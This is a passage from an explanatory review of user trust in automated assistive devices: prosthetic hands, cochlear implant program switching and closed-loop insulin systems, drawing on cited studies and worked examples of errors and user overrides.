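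Users can rely more on a prosthetic hand if they can predict when it will fail, even if its overall error rate stays the same. Suppose a hand fails in 5 of every 100 grasps. If the failures seem random, each grasp carries a 5% risk, and a user who won't accept that risk of spilling wine won't use the hand to carry a glass. Now suppose that all five failures occur among the ten grasps made with the arm raised, so that half of those grasps fail. This pattern is plausible, because Jabban and colleagues note that some arm positions disturb the contact between electrode and skin and make control unpredictable. A user who knows the pattern can rely on the prosthesis for the remaining 90 grasps and use their other hand to reach high shelves.

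The interviews do not prove that users reason this way, and they suggest that knowing the cause of a hand's errors isn't always enough to make users trust it. The three Swedish men already blamed interference for their old hands' errors, but they still distrusted those hands. Presumably the explanation didn't help because they couldn't predict when interference would occur. Knowing a cause seems to help only if it allows the user to predict the next error, or someone else to remove the cause.

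Errors also became rarer when the men got their implants, and this alone could explain both the wineglass and the new willingness to report faults. An experiment to separate the two explanations would have to keep the error rate constant, tell only some users what caused the errors, and record which tasks each group gave up.

Body-powered prostheses offer an indirect comparison. Their users tend to feel less uncertain than myoelectric users because a cable connects them directly to the device, according to the review *The Technological and Psychological Aspects of Upper Limb Prostheses Abandonment* (2025). The cable also lets them feel what the device is doing, so they probably have a better idea of whether they caused a slip.

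### Does feeling the grip increase trust?

Most of the people Jabban and colleagues interviewed had never tried sensory feedback, but they named greater trust as its main benefit. The three Swedish men had used it at home for six months to two years. A sensor in the prosthetic thumb triggered electrical pulses to a nerve, from about 5 a second for a light grip to 30 for a strong one. The pulses stopped after five seconds for safety.

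One of the three men could tell a light grip from a firm one, often without looking, and felt more confident handling a glass or his phone. The other two had trouble telling grip levels apart and still relied on their eyes. One of these two felt the thumb's contact in his middle finger. The other saw no benefit in feeling that he had grasped something, since he could already see that. He said he would rather feel when he was losing his grip, which would tell him when to step in.

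All three attributed their trust to better control, which suggests that people who have only imagined sensory feedback may overestimate what it does for trust. But their feedback was an early version, and its signal was weakest at the moment of contact, when the user most needs it. Middleton and Ortiz-Catalan say that newer methods give a clear sensation at contact and release. Feedback also has to be reliable. If it varies with arm position, as muscle control does, the user has to interpret two uncertain signals instead of one.

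### Why people give up a prosthesis

Abandonment rates are a poor measure of distrust, because people also give up prostheses for other reasons. The rates also vary widely, partly because researchers count different things. Salminger and colleagues (2020), in *Current rates of prosthetic usage in upper-limb amputees*, cite earlier studies in which from 9% to 81% of people used a prosthesis, and a large review in which about one person in five rejected theirs. Many of those studies recruited patients at the clinics that fitted the devices, and so missed those who had stopped coming. To avoid this, Salminger and colleagues wrote to 68 people from the records of Austrian accident hospitals. Of the 25 who replied, 11 (44%) did not use a prosthesis.

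Resnik, Ekerholm and colleagues (2019), in *A national study of Veterans with major upper limb amputation*, interviewed 808 American veterans by telephone. Among those missing one arm, 60% used a prosthesis, 33% had stopped using one and 7% had never used one. Of those who had ever used one, 36% had stopped altogether. But half of all those missing one arm had stopped using some prosthesis at some point, often while keeping or later getting another. Counting rejected devices therefore gives a higher rate than counting people who no longer use any.

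Better technology has not clearly made people more likely to use a prosthesis. In the Austrian survey, 6 of the 11 people who lost an arm after 2006 used one, compared with 7 of the 13 who had lost an arm earlier. *Beyond the Device*, a 2026 editorial, treats this as a direct test of the idea that better hands would reduce abandonment, and looks to care providers for the explanation instead. But the survey was so small that it could easily have missed a substantial improvement.

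Among Austrians who did not use a prosthesis, seven out of ten cited discomfort, seven out of ten cited weight, and five out of ten cited function. Cost was not a factor because public insurance pays for prostheses there. In the United States, by contrast, up to 48% of people who didn't wear one cited personal cost, according to a study that Salminger and colleagues mention. Researchers can therefore easily separate distrust from cost by studying a country where insurance covers prostheses, but separating distrust from discomfort and weight is much harder.

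The most direct evidence on distrust comes from the veterans. Of those who had given up a myoelectric device, 50.0% said it was broken or unreliable, compared with 30.1% of those who had given up a body-powered one. The difference may not show that muscle control creates extra distrust, because the answer covers both a hand that has worn out and a hand that opens when it shouldn't, and only the second is clearly a matter of trust in its control. People who gave up myoelectric devices were also more likely to complain of fuss, poor function and weight, so they may just have had more complaints of every kind.

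A single fault can also give a user several reasons to abandon a hand. A poorly fitting socket is uncomfortable, and if it lets the electrodes shift on the skin, it also causes signals to be misread. A user who stops wearing the hand could truthfully cite comfort, function or reliability. Unreliability is clearly a common complaint about abandoned myoelectric hands, but the surveys can't show how many people would have kept one that was just as heavy but never misfired.

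Some people give up on the hand before they could have learned when to trust it. Five of the Austrians had used a prosthesis and then stopped, four of them within a month.

Continued use is just as hard to interpret. In the 2024 survey by Resnik and colleagues, people missing both hands or arms gave their prostheses the lowest usability ratings, which combined qualities such as comfort and ease of use. Yet they used them the most, with 94% wearing one daily, probably because they had no other hand to use.

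The same survey included a short scale called "Prosthesis Trust", which is narrower than its name suggests. Its three questions cover only caring for a baby and fear of hurting or scaring someone with the prosthesis. Users of cosmetic prostheses had the highest average score, at 53.0, compared with 46.7 for users of body-powered ones. A hand with no active grip can't crush anyone's fingers, so it scores well on this scale even though it can do little. The answers to the three questions were also only loosely consistent.

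### Who made the movement?

Knowing whether they felt they were making a movement helps users judge whether an error was theirs or the hand's. Psychologists call this feeling the sense of agency. *Embodied Cooperation to Promote Forgiving Interactions With Autonomous Machines* distinguishes it from the sense that a limb is part of one's body, and says it arises when the result of an action matches what the brain predicted. The Swedish men lost their sense of agency when interference moved their old prosthetic arms. They said it felt as if something in the environment was in control.

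In *Body ownership and agency altered by an electromyographically controlled robotic arm*, 15 people without amputations and three with below-elbow amputations bent and straightened a robotic wrist by tensing their forearm muscles. Both groups felt agency over the arm, the sense that they were causing its movements. Because the arm followed their muscle signals throughout, the experiment did not test what happens when a hand acts partly by itself.

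Researchers have studied partly automatic movement mainly in virtual settings. In *Agency and Performance of Reach-to-Grasp With Modified Control of a Virtual Hand*, participants controlled a virtual hand with their own while the experimenters varied the virtual hand's speed, added noise to its movement or partly automated it. A beep followed each successful grasp, and participants estimated the time between the two. This method relies on intentional binding, the tendency to judge the gap between an action and its result as shorter when the action was intentional. Endo, Fröhner and colleagues (2020) also used intentional binding in *Effect of External Force on Agency in Physical Human-Machine Interaction* to study how a machine's assisting force affects agency in people without disabilities.

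This method infers how much control people felt from their time estimates instead of asking them directly, but those estimates are weak evidence of trust. Mistakes in a virtual grasp have no physical consequences, such as a crushed cup, and a participant who feels less agency over the grasp might still be happy to let the machine do the work.

If the sense of agency depends on results matching predictions, a hand that helps correctly may feel fully under the user's control, and only its errors will feel foreign, which would make them easy to notice. But the user could also feel responsible for an assisted grasp that the machine got wrong, and respond by practicing a muscle signal that didn't cause the error. Both reactions are possible with the hand that Trout and colleagues built. Users of conventional hands have not had to tell a machine's decisions from their own, so their accounts are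 a better guide to how people react to a misread signal than to how they would react to a wrong decision.

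## Automatic program switching in cochlear implants

A cochlear implant's processor can make errors that the user has no way to notice, whereas the user of a prosthetic hand can see it crush a cup, even if the cause is unclear. If the processor treats a voice from behind as noise and turns it down, the user may never know that anyone spoke. This is a particular problem when the processor changes its own settings to suit the surroundings.

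### From sound to settings

Before the processor converts sound into electrical pulses, it has to reduce noise that would drown out speech. Baumann and colleagues describe two methods. The first, called noise reduction, splits the sound into frequency bands, estimates how far the speech in each band stands out from the noise, and turns down the bands where noise dominates. It works well on steady noise but does little against other people's voices. The second, directional microphones, combines the signals from two or more microphones to turn down sound from certain directions. A fixed directional microphone always turns down the same directions, while an adaptive one estimates where the noise is coming from and is least sensitive in that direction.

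Because these methods help in some places and do harm in others, a scene classifier chooses between them. *Ecological Momentary Assessment to Obtain Signal Processing Technology Preference* (Hey, Hersbach and colleagues, 2022) describes the classifier in the Nucleus 6, a processor from the Australian company Cochlear. It measures features of the sound such as level, frequencies and modulation (how strongly the level rises and falls). The level of speech varies much more than that of a fan's hum. A decision tree, a sequence of simple tests on these features, then assigns the sound to one of six scenes: speech, speech in noise, noise, wind, quiet or music. The developers trained the tree on recordings that people had labeled.

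Each scene has its own settings. The table compares them across three processors, leaving out wind. *Interleaved Acoustic Environments* (Eichenauer, Baumann and colleagues, 2021) gives the settings for the Nucleus 6, and *Improved Speech Recognition with Automated ForwardFocus* (Jones, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives those for Cochlear's newer Kanso 3. ForwardFocus turns down several sources of noise behind the user at once. The last column shows the stronger of two automatic modes in a processor from another maker, MED-EL, as described in *Improved performance with automatic sound management 3 in the MED-EL SONNET 2*.

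| Scene | Nucleus 6: microphone | Kanso 3: ForwardFocus | Sonnet 2, strong mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | Standard | Minimal | Keeps the previous settings |
| Speech | Standard | Minimal | Adaptive microphone, strong noise reduction |
| Speech in noise | Adaptive | Maximal | Adaptive microphone, strong noise reduction |
| Noise | Fixed directional | Maximal | Adaptive microphone, strong noise reduction |
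| Music | Standard | Minimal | Equally sensitive in all directions, no noise reduction |

The effect of a classification error depends on these settings. If the Nucleus 6 misclassifies speech in noise as speech without noise, the user loses the adaptive microphone just when it would help. In the Sonnet 2's strong mode, the same error changes only how the processor treats sudden noises, but this mode also suppresses sound when someone is talking in an otherwise quiet room.

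### Why switching is slow

Processors usually take a few tens of seconds to classify a new scene and switch, according to Baumann and colleagues. The delay is deliberate, because users would find frequent changes disturbing. If the processor reacted at once, a passing truck could change the sound of a conversation twice within a few seconds.

The cost is that the old program keeps running for a while after the scene has changed. If every new scene needs a different program, the share of time spent in the wrong one is

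share = switching time / length of scene

If each scene lasts 60 seconds and the processor takes 15 seconds to switch programs, the wrong program runs a quarter of the time. That share falls to 2.5% with ten-minute scenes and rises to 75% with 20-second scenes. Cutting the switching time to 5 seconds would lower the share for 60-second scenes to about 8%, but the processor would then react to more brief sounds.

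However, many scene changes do not require a new program. The Nucleus 6 uses the same microphone setting for quiet, speech and music, so the microphone is unaffected if the classifier is slow to tell them apart. If only half of all scene changes required a different setting, the 25% would fall to 12.5%.

### A test with changing surroundings

Earlier tests of scene classifiers had used one unchanging environment at a time. Eichenauer and colleagues tested whether the Nucleus 6 classifier would still help when the environment kept changing. Their participants were 16 people with one implant, 16 with two, and 18 with normal hearing. They listened to sentences in a room with 128 loudspeakers, which could reproduce the echoes of a lecture hall. One of the five test environments had echoes but no noise. The other four had either a single steady noise or four fluctuating ones, with or without echoes.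 The environment changed at random after every five sentences.

The main measure was the speech reception threshold, which is how loud speech has to be, relative to the noise, for the listener to understand half the words. Implant users took the test once with automatic switching and once with the standard microphone setting throughout. Automatic switching lowered the average threshold by 2.4 decibels for people with one implant and by 1.3 decibels for people with two. A 2.4-decibel drop means a listener can still understand half the words when the noise is about 1.7 times as powerful.

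This closed only a small part of the gap to normal hearing, which was about 13 decibels for people with one implant and 9 for people with two. The benefit also varied with the environment. In a trial run, one person wearing two processors read out the scene that each had chosen:

| Noise | Scenes chosen in the trial run | Gain with one implant | Gain with two implants |
|---|---|---|---|
| One steady noise, no echoes | Speech in noise on one side, speech on the other | 4.2 dB | 4.1 dB |
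| One steady noise, echoes | Speech in noise | 2.9 dB | 2.6 dB |
| Four fluctuating noises, no echoes | Speech | −0.2 dB (not significant) | 1.0 dB (not significant) |
| Four fluctuating noises, echoes | Speech in noise | 2.7 dB | 0.6 dB (not significant) |

With four fluctuating noises and no echoes, the classifier did not detect the noise and stayed in its standard setting, so turning on automatic switching changed little. This probably explains why there was no significant benefit. In the first row, the left and right processors classified the scene differently. This could make sounds harder to locate, but people with two implants still benefited as much as people with one. In the environment with echoes and no noise, the classifier could not identify the scene and kept whichever program it had used before, so the same room could sound different depending on where the user had just been.

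Eichenauer and colleagues did not record the classifier's choices during the main test, so the evidence linking its errors to benefit comes from the trial run. They also played 12 seconds of speech at the start of each environment to give the classifier time to respond, which hid much of the harm from slow switching. They compared automatic switching only with never switching, and they note that in an unchanging noisy place, a user who manually selects the speech-in-noise program may do better than the classifier.

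The newer Kanso 3 may work better with competing voices. Jones and colleagues tested 17 users with talkers behind them or at their sides. Adding automatic ForwardFocus to the automatic program improved their thresholds by 2.00 decibels in one arrangement of talkers and 1.43 in another. All four authors worked for Cochlear at the time.

### How often users switch by hand

Users who do not want automatic switching can change programs themselves, but they seldom do. *Manual Switching Between Programs Intended for Specific Real-Life Listening Environments* (2024) reports data logged by the processors of 15 adult implant users, whose average age was 69. They were given one program for quiet and one for noise, with extensive advice on when to use each. The noise program helped them understand speech in noise, but they switched less than once a day on average, and the processor was in the intended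 program only 60% of the time.

Sixty percent is not much better than the 50% expected by chance. In the laboratory, the same people had correctly identified four out of five listening environments, so failing to recognize noise probably explains only part of the result. The 60% was also measured against the processor's own classification, so users who disagreed with it for a good reason were still counted as wrong.

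By the formula above, a classifier that made no errors but took 15 seconds to switch would match this 60% if scenes lasted 37.5 seconds, and would do better if they lasted longer. Slow switching is therefore a smaller problem than it first appears, at least compared with manual switching. According to Jones and colleagues' summary of the study, 10 of the 15 users preferred automatic switching. They found it easier, were reminded less often of their hearing loss, and didn't have to worry about choosing the right program. These reasons are more about saving effort than believing that the classifier chooses well.

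Hearing aid users also tend to stay in one program. Pasta, Szatmari and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Provision and Context of Use of Hearing Aid Listening Programs*, analyzed logs from 32,336 people whose hearing aids were connected to a smartphone app. Those with more than one program spent 78% of their time in the default. A smaller group of 1,312 people who switched programs made 332,271 selections over four months, including switches back to the default, or about two per person per day.

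Some of these hearing aid users seem to have switched to the speech-in-noise program before walking into a noisy place, since their surroundings became louder and noisier in the minutes after they chose it. A classifier based on current sound cannot anticipate such a change, so a user can contribute something even when the classifier is accurate. These users are not typical, since all of them had installed the app.

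Staying in the automatic program is weak evidence of trust. *Is there evidence for the added value and correct use* (2017), a review of 19 studies of hearing aids, notes that professionals often tell people to leave the default on unless they have trouble following speech. Participants in Jones and colleagues' study reported using the automatic program for 12.6 hours a day and the alternative for 0.6, but the researchers had encouraged them to use the automatic one as much as possible.

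### What users prefer when they can compare

In a 2022 pilot by Hey and colleagues, 11 implant users compared two programs in daily life for two weeks. One program used an adaptive directional microphone and the other used ForwardFocus, but the participants' remote controls labeled them only "1" and "2". The researchers asked participants to switch between the programs in different places and then press a button to vote for the one they preferred. The classifier logged the scene at each vote but did not change the program.

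The participants cast 205 votes. Two participants preferred ForwardFocus regardless of the scene, three preferred different programs in different scenes, and six had no clear preference. A classifier that switched between the two programs would sometimes have given the first two people a program they did not want. But ForwardFocus had done better in laboratory tests, so their preference matched the setting that is best on average.

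The three people whose preferences varied are more of a problem for a classifier that applies the same rules to everyone. Across the whole group, the scene had no significant effect on which program people chose, so the average result gives no reason to switch between these two programs. But the evidence is thin, because one of the three cast only nine votes. Four of the six people without a clear preference voted less than once a day, and might have shown one with more votes.

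An earlier study of noise reduction gives stronger evidence that the average can mislead. Hey, Hocke and colleagues (2016), in *A clinical assessment of cochlear implant recipient performance*, tested 23 people who were changing to a newer processor. Each person used it for at least two weeks with noise reduction, which was part of the default settings, and at least two weeks without. On average, thresholds in noise improved by 1.6 decibels with noise reduction and by 1.0 without it, a difference that was not significant, but six of the 23 people gained more without it. The researchers suggest that future classifiers could use individual settings for each scene, but finding those settings would take extra testing in both quiet and noise.

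Someone might also understand more words with one program but find the other more pleasant. Hey and colleagues leave open whether the people in their pilot would score better on a speech test with the program they voted for.

### Errors that users cannot hear

The pilot gave users a chance to hear the alternative, which automatic switching normally takes away. A user whose processor fails to reduce the noise in a restaurant hears the noise and can try another program, but if the processor suppresses a sound the user wanted, the user may hear nothing that reveals the error. Baumann and colleagues warn that strong noise reduction and narrowly focused microphones could cause users to miss warning sounds such as traffic.

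A processor can seem more reliable than it is if the user doesn't notice when it removes a voice. Suppose it chooses badly in 10 scenes out of 100, letting in noise in six and removing a voice the user wanted to hear in four. A user who notices only the noise counts six errors. If an update then makes the suppression stronger, the processor might let in noise in three scenes and remove a voice in nine. The user now counts three errors instead of six and trusts the processor more, although the total has risen from 10 to 12.

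These numbers are invented. To find real ones, researchers would have to record what reached the microphones and ask users afterward which of those sounds they had wanted to hear. Users do notice some suppression. In preliminary work for the 2016 study, some participants said that noise reduction made sounds too soft in places with little noise. For some, it also lowered recognition of quiet words by about ten percentage points. The researchers changed a setting to bring the soft sounds back.

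Even when nothing is missing, a program's benefit is hard for one person to detect. In the 2016 study, results on the speech test in noise varied enough that a person's threshold had to change by 2.2 decibels before the researchers could treat the change as real. Eichenauer and colleagues' study used a version of the same test, and the average benefit of automatic switching was about that size or smaller. If a controlled test in a soundproof booth can barely detect such a difference in one person, that person is unlikely to notice it in everyday settings such as a dinner conversation.

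The Kanso 3 users' own ratings are consistent with this. Despite the improvement in the laboratory, they rated their everyday hearing 6.07 out of 10 with the new processor and 6.06 with their old one. The comparison is imperfect because most of them already had a version of ForwardFocus they could turn on by hand, and most had also switched from a processor worn behind the ear to one worn off the ear.

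Users can get some evidence from other sources. The Nucleus 6 remote control shows which scene the classifier has detected, so a user who sees "speech" in a noisy café can tell that something is wrong. A companion can tell the user that they called out and got no answer. Clinics can also look for unsuitable program choices in the processor's logs, as *Cochlear implant microphone check using data logging* describes. The logs record the scenes the classifier detected and the hours spent in each program, but they can't show which sounds the user wanted to hear.

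An audible sign of switching would also help, though it conflicts with the aim of making switching unobtrusive. Writing in *Hearing Aids*, Moore (2026), a hearing scientist who wears a hearing aid, describes trying one whose vent opened in quiet and closed in noise. It did not always switch correctly, and Moore could tell when it switched only because the vent made a cracking sound.

### Neural networks

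Some hearing aids use a neural network instead of choosing among a few fixed scenes. According to Moore, the network converts features of the sound directly into settings and may adjust several settings in small steps. This could suit mixed surroundings better than assigning them to one category. It could also make errors harder to notice, since there may be no single moment of switching and no simple scene name to show on a remote control.

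Moore finds little evidence on how accurate automatic classifiers are in daily life, and rates those in current hearing aids between 5 and 8 out of 10, depending on the device. General audio research suggests that recognizing scenes is still difficult. *Research on Acoustic Scene Classification Based on Time–Frequency–Wavelet Fusion Network* (Bi and Yang, 2025) reports an average accuracy of 56.16% on a public collection of city sounds, where differences between cities and recording devices make the task harder. The network was not designed for a hearing device, so this figure does not predict how often an implant would choose the wrong program.

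Much recent work on neural networks for cochlear implants aims to separate sounds rather than identify the listening environment. *Speech and music source separation for cochlear implant users*, published in January 2026, is an example. The 2026 review *Research progress and prospects of cochlear implant technology* finds that the evidence for such networks comes mainly from small clinical studies and offline simulations. Running them on the device in real time also takes a lot of power.

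Better recognition would not remove every error, because the right setting depends on what the user wants to hear. Moore gives the example of music with several people talking. In a restaurant, the user probably doesn't want to hear the music, and a directional microphone would help. In a jazz club, the user may have come for the music, and the microphone should pick up sound from all around. Cameras that choose a prosthetic hand's grip have the same limitation.

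### Who should have automatic switching

Many users would like to put on their processor in the morning and take it off at night without thinking about it in between, as people do with glasses. Baumann and colleagues (2025) consider automatic switching a reasonable way to achieve this, though not for everyone, and advise audiologists to discuss it with each user, taking into account age, comfort with technology, and how varied the user's surroundings are. Someone who spends most of the day in a quiet home has less to gain than someone who moves between meetings, trains and restaurants. Automatic programs often use only moderate settings, which limits the harm if the classifier is wrong.

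A fitting guide from the manufacturer, Cochlear, gives similar but shorter advice, suggesting that audiologists consider enabling either automatic or manual ForwardFocus. Baumann and colleagues recommend offering few programs of any kind at the first fitting, so that the user can get used to hearing through the implant. They also recommend turning automatic switching off while the audiologist sets the limits of stimulation, because a program change would affect the result.

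For small children, they advise leaving automatic scene detection off at first and avoiding strong noise reduction and adaptive microphones where possible. Children need to hear everyday sounds realistically while their hearing develops, and to learn where sounds come from. They are also less able than adults to notice when the processor suppresses a sound. An adult who lost their hearing late in life remembers what traffic sounds like and may notice that it is too faint, but a child born deaf has only heard it through the processor.

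## What a closed-loop insulin system decides and how users override it

A closed-loop insulin system logs its readings and doses, so its users can see much more of what it does than cochlear implant users can see of what their processor does. But a dose takes hours to have its full effect, so users who step in are often reacting to a glucose reading that doesn't yet reflect what the system has done.

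### The rules of Control-IQ

Control-IQ is a hybrid system that runs on the t:slim X2, an insulin pump from the American company Tandem. *What training and support do people need* (Lawton, Kyle and colleagues, 2025) describes its rules. The algorithm forecasts glucose 30 minutes ahead from the sensor's glucose readings and the insulin already delivered, and it can change the basal rate every five minutes. The thresholds below are in mmol/L, and multiplying by 18 gives mg/dL.

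| Forecast for 30 minutes ahead | What the pump does |
|---|---|
| Above 10.0 | Gives an automatic correction dose aimed at 6.1, at most once an hour |
| Above 8.9 | Raises the basal rate |
| 6.3 to 8.9 | Follows the basal rate in the user's settings |
| Below 6.3 | Lowers the basal rate |
| 3.9 or below | Suspends basal insulin, then resumes it gradually as the value rises |

Suppose someone eats a bigger lunch than they entered in the pump. At 1:00 the forecast is 8.7, so the basal rate stays as programmed. At 1:05 it is 9.3, and the pump raises the rate. At 1:15 it reaches 10.4, and the pump adds a correction dose. If the forecast is still above 10.0 five minutes later, the pump can only adjust the basal rate, because it can't give another automatic correction until 2:15. If the forecast drops below 6.3 later in the afternoon, the pump starts to reduce insulin delivery.

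Acting on a forecast gives the insulin more time to work, but it can make the pump's behavior look odd. The user may see a correction dose at a reading of 9.2, or a reduced basal rate while glucose is still 8. The pump can lower glucose by giving more insulin, but it has much less power to raise glucose because it can only withhold insulin and wait.

Two modes change the targets. In sleep mode, which users can schedule or turn on by hand, the algorithm aims for 6.3 to 6.7 and gives no automatic corrections, so it relies on the basal rate alone. In exercise mode, it still gives automatic corrections but aims for 7.9 to 8.9, which leaves more room for glucose to fall during activity.

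### What is left to the user

The user's largest remaining task is the meal bolus, which requires estimating the carbohydrate in the food, preferably before eating. Users also have to turn on exercise mode, because the sensor measures only glucose and can't detect exercise until it has affected glucose levels.

The user and the clinic also influence doses less visibly, by providing the numbers the pump uses to calculate them. These include the basal rate, the carbohydrate ratio (how many grams one unit of insulin covers) and the correction factor (how far one unit lowers glucose). Users can store up to six sets of these numbers. If a number is wrong, the pump can follow its rules correctly and still give the wrong dose. For example, if the correction factor is set to 2 mmol/L per unit, lowering glucose from 12.1 to 6.1 mmol/L would take 3 units. If each unit actually lowers this person's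 glucose by 3 mmol/L, the same dose lowers it to 3.1, which is dangerously low, and later corrections will repeat the error.

The 22 adults whom Lawton and colleagues interviewed in Scotland had all used the same pump before and carried over their old settings when they started Control-IQ. For most, staff had to change the settings repeatedly before the system worked well. A few, mostly people whose diabetes was already well controlled, needed little or no adjustment. One person's glucose control got worse at first, and staff found errors in several settings. Distrusting the system before staff corrected the settings was reasonable, because it was performing badly.

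### Five ways to override

Users have several ways to replace or counteract the system's decisions, and each affects what the system does next:

| Override | First effect | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Giving an extra correction dose | More insulin | The dose overlaps with insulin the system has already given |
| Eating | Glucose rises | The system responds to the rise with more insulin |
| Changing the settings | Larger or smaller doses | The change lasts until someone reverses it |
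| Switching automation off | The pump returns to its programmed rate | The system no longer cuts insulin when glucose falls |
| Entering carbohydrates never eaten | More insulin | The false meal distorts forecasts and records |

Eating is the only one of these that counteracts insulin already in the body, so even people who otherwise leave the system alone still need to do it. The system can account for an extra dose more easily if it comes from the pump, which records it. An injection from an insulin pen isn't recorded, so the system's glucose forecast would be too high until glucose began to fall.

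Switching off automation can remove the protection a user needs most. One person Lawton and colleagues interviewed panicked when glucose dropped sharply after meals and turned the system off, which also stopped the automatic cuts in basal insulin that limit such drops. Staff advised entering carbohydrates more precisely, which suggests that the meal doses were the problem.

### When doses overlap

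Insulin stacking means giving insulin while an earlier dose is still working. For example, suppose one unit lowers a user's glucose by 2 mmol/L and that glucose would otherwise stay level. At noon the user's glucose is 12.1 mmol/L, and bringing it down to 6.1 takes 3 units. The system gives 1.8 units as an automatic correction and leaves the other 1.2 for later adjustments.

At 12:20 the reading is still 12.1, because the insulin has barely begun to work. The user concludes that the system isn't coping, calculates a dose from the reading alone and gives another 3 units. Once all the insulin has acted,

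glucose = 12.1 − 2 × (1.8 + 3) = 2.5 mmol/L

This is well below 3.9, the lower limit of the usual target range. If the user had subtracted the 1.8 units already given, the extra dose would have been 1.2 units and glucose would have settled at 6.1.

The system counts the manual dose, so its glucose forecast drops and it reduces and then suspends the basal insulin. At a basal rate of 0.6 units an hour, however, the pump has to stop for three hours to hold back the surplus 1.8 units, and much of the surplus will have acted by then. The suspension makes the low glucose milder, but the user probably still has to eat something. If they eat too much, glucose climbs again and the system gives more insulin.

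To the user, the system seems to have let glucose stay high, then crash, then rise again. The user would have to check the log to see that the manual dose started the sequence. Someone who blames the system may step in even sooner next time.

### Meals that were never eaten

Entering carbohydrates that the user hasn't eaten also adds insulin, but it gives the system false information about why more is needed. For *Variability of Glycemic Outcomes and Insulin Requirements Throughout the Menstrual Cycle*, Mewes, Wäldchen and colleagues (2022) interviewed 12 women with type 1 diabetes who used open-source systems, which connect ordinary pumps and sensors to an algorithm that people with diabetes developed and shared online. One woman changed her basal rate when she needed more insulin, and if that wasn't enough, she added "fake carbs". The algorithm then counted food she hadn't eaten and, as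 she put it, reacted "a little more aggressively".

After causing an extra dose of insulin, the false carbohydrate entry can also delay the algorithm's response to that dose. Control-IQ lowers the basal rate when its glucose forecast falls below 6.3 mmol/L. Another algorithm might use the same threshold but include undigested carbohydrate in its forecast, with every 5 grams raising glucose by 1 mmol/L. Suppose its user enters 20 grams and eats nothing. An hour later glucose is falling, and a forecast based only on the readings and the insulin would be 5.8, low enough to lower the basal rate. But the algorithm's forecast still includes 5 grams to be absorbed in the next half hour. This raises the forecast to 6.8, so the algorithm leaves the basal rate unchanged.

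Control-IQ should be less vulnerable to this second effect, since Lawton and colleagues say it forecasts from glucose and delivered insulin, not carbohydrate. A false meal entry would work much like a manual correction, with the same risk of stacking, but it would still leave a misleading record. A nurse who saw glucose drop after every 20-gram "snack" might conclude that the user was getting too much insulin per gram and change the carbohydrate ratio, which would leave real meals short of insulin. An algorithm that learns from past meals could make the same mistake.

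Not entering real food causes a similar problem. One of the people in Scotland used to eat small amounts without entering them. After talking with study staff about how this confused the data, that person now gives a small dose even for 5 grams.

### Why users step in

Other researchers interviewed 32 people about trust after a trial of a hybrid closed-loop system. They found that trust depended on the circumstances, the system and the person using it. Participants tried to override the system when they didn't trust it, and those who trusted it had less work to do managing their diabetes and felt less stress. The researchers suggested that systems could offer different levels of control depending on how much users trust them.

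The interviews by Lawton and colleagues give examples of all three influences, though they concern another system. Exercise was a circumstance nearly everyone struggled with. Poor settings made the system less reliable. As for the person, several people who described themselves as controlling or perfectionist found it hard to watch glucose rise or fall without intervening. One said, "I really did fight the machine for a good couple of months". Another had to be talked out of thinking their own decisions were better than the pump's.

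But some of the overriding had little to do with distrust. One person had years of practice giving a correction as soon as glucose began to rise, and did it "without thinking about it really". The same person made adjustments to improve the percentage on the screen, which they called vanity. Another blamed 40 years of habit. Counting overrides would therefore exaggerate how much these people distrusted the system. It might also suggest the wrong remedy, because evidence that the algorithm works well won't necessarily stop someone who presses the button out of habit.

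The research nurses encouraged participants to trust the system and leave it alone. Several found this helpful, and it is probably good advice for someone who tends to stack doses. But it is poor advice while the settings are wrong, because it teaches people to rely on the device before it is reliable. In the Scottish study, staff also reviewed the data and corrected the settings, so the encouragement came with improvements in reliability. Participants doubted that ordinary clinics would have time for both.

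These accounts come from 22 experienced pump users at one clinic, and Lawton and colleagues didn't compare them with the users' dosing records. Some participants believed they would have done better if they had interfered less, but the study can't show whether they were right.

### Does stepping in help?

Data on larger groups seem at first to contradict them. In *Bolusing frequency and amount impacts glucose control during hybrid closed-loop*, Bally, Thabit and colleagues (2017) analyzed four weeks of home use of an early version of the Cambridge system, another hybrid. People who gave themselves boluses more often had a higher time in range (*r* = 0.33), the share of time that glucose stays between 3.9 and 10.0 mmol/L (70 to 180 mg/dL). They did not spend more time below range.

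*Biobehavioral Changes Following Transition to Automated Insulin Delivery* (Kovatchev, Singh and colleagues, 2022) found nearly the same correlation, 0.36, among 19,354 people who had moved to Control-IQ. Two of the four authors worked for Tandem. With correlations of this size, the number of doses accounts for about 11 to 13% of the variation in time in range.

Bally and colleagues couldn't separate meal boluses from corrections, so their correlations may largely mean that people who remember their meal doses do better. A hybrid system is designed to receive a meal bolus from the user and can't keep up with the rise in glucose without one, whereas it can make corrections itself. The study also combined two groups, recruited for having well-controlled or poorly controlled diabetes. The well-controlled group gave 6.0 boluses a day and the other 4.7, and this difference alone could produce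 much of the correlation.

Kovatchev and colleagues counted manual corrections and meal boluses separately. After users switched from a simpler system that only suspended insulin when it predicted a low, manual corrections fell from 2.7 a day to 1.8, while meal boluses stayed at about 3.7. Average time in range rose from 58.4% to 70.5%. Users apparently left some of the corrections to the new system and kept giving the meal boluses it still required, which is roughly what good calibration would look like.

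After the switch, the people who had started with the lowest average glucose still gave the most corrections, at 2.5 a day, compared with 1.3 among those who had started with the highest. Frequent correcting is therefore compatible with good control, but this doesn't show that the corrections caused it. People who correct often had better control before the switch, and they may also count carbohydrates more carefully. To test whether correcting helps, researchers would have to ask some users, chosen at random, to leave high readings to the system, then compare their time in range and their lows with those of users who keep correcting.

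Users have the best reason to override the system when they have information that the sensor lacks. The women whom Mewes and colleagues interviewed noticed that their insulin needs changed over the menstrual cycle. One called the first two weeks "so nice" and the second half a "disaster zone". Research gives designers no simple rule to program. Laboratory studies disagree about whether the body responds less to insulin in the second half, and a small pilot with glucose sensors found patterns that differed among four women but stayed consistent from one cycle to the next in each of them. A woman who has tracked her own cycles may therefore forecast her needs better than an algorithm designed for everyone.

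Their systems often had no place to enter this information. One woman recorded the first day of her period in a field meant for the age of the insulin in her pump. Others changed their settings or used a temporary override that scaled the system's parameters to 110% or 120%. Illness, unusual meals and planned exercise raise the same problem. In *Participants' Experiences of, and Views About, Daytime Use*, most of the 24 adults, adolescents and parents interviewed about a hybrid system wanted to tell it about things like changed routines once they came to trust it.

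### Boost and Ease-off

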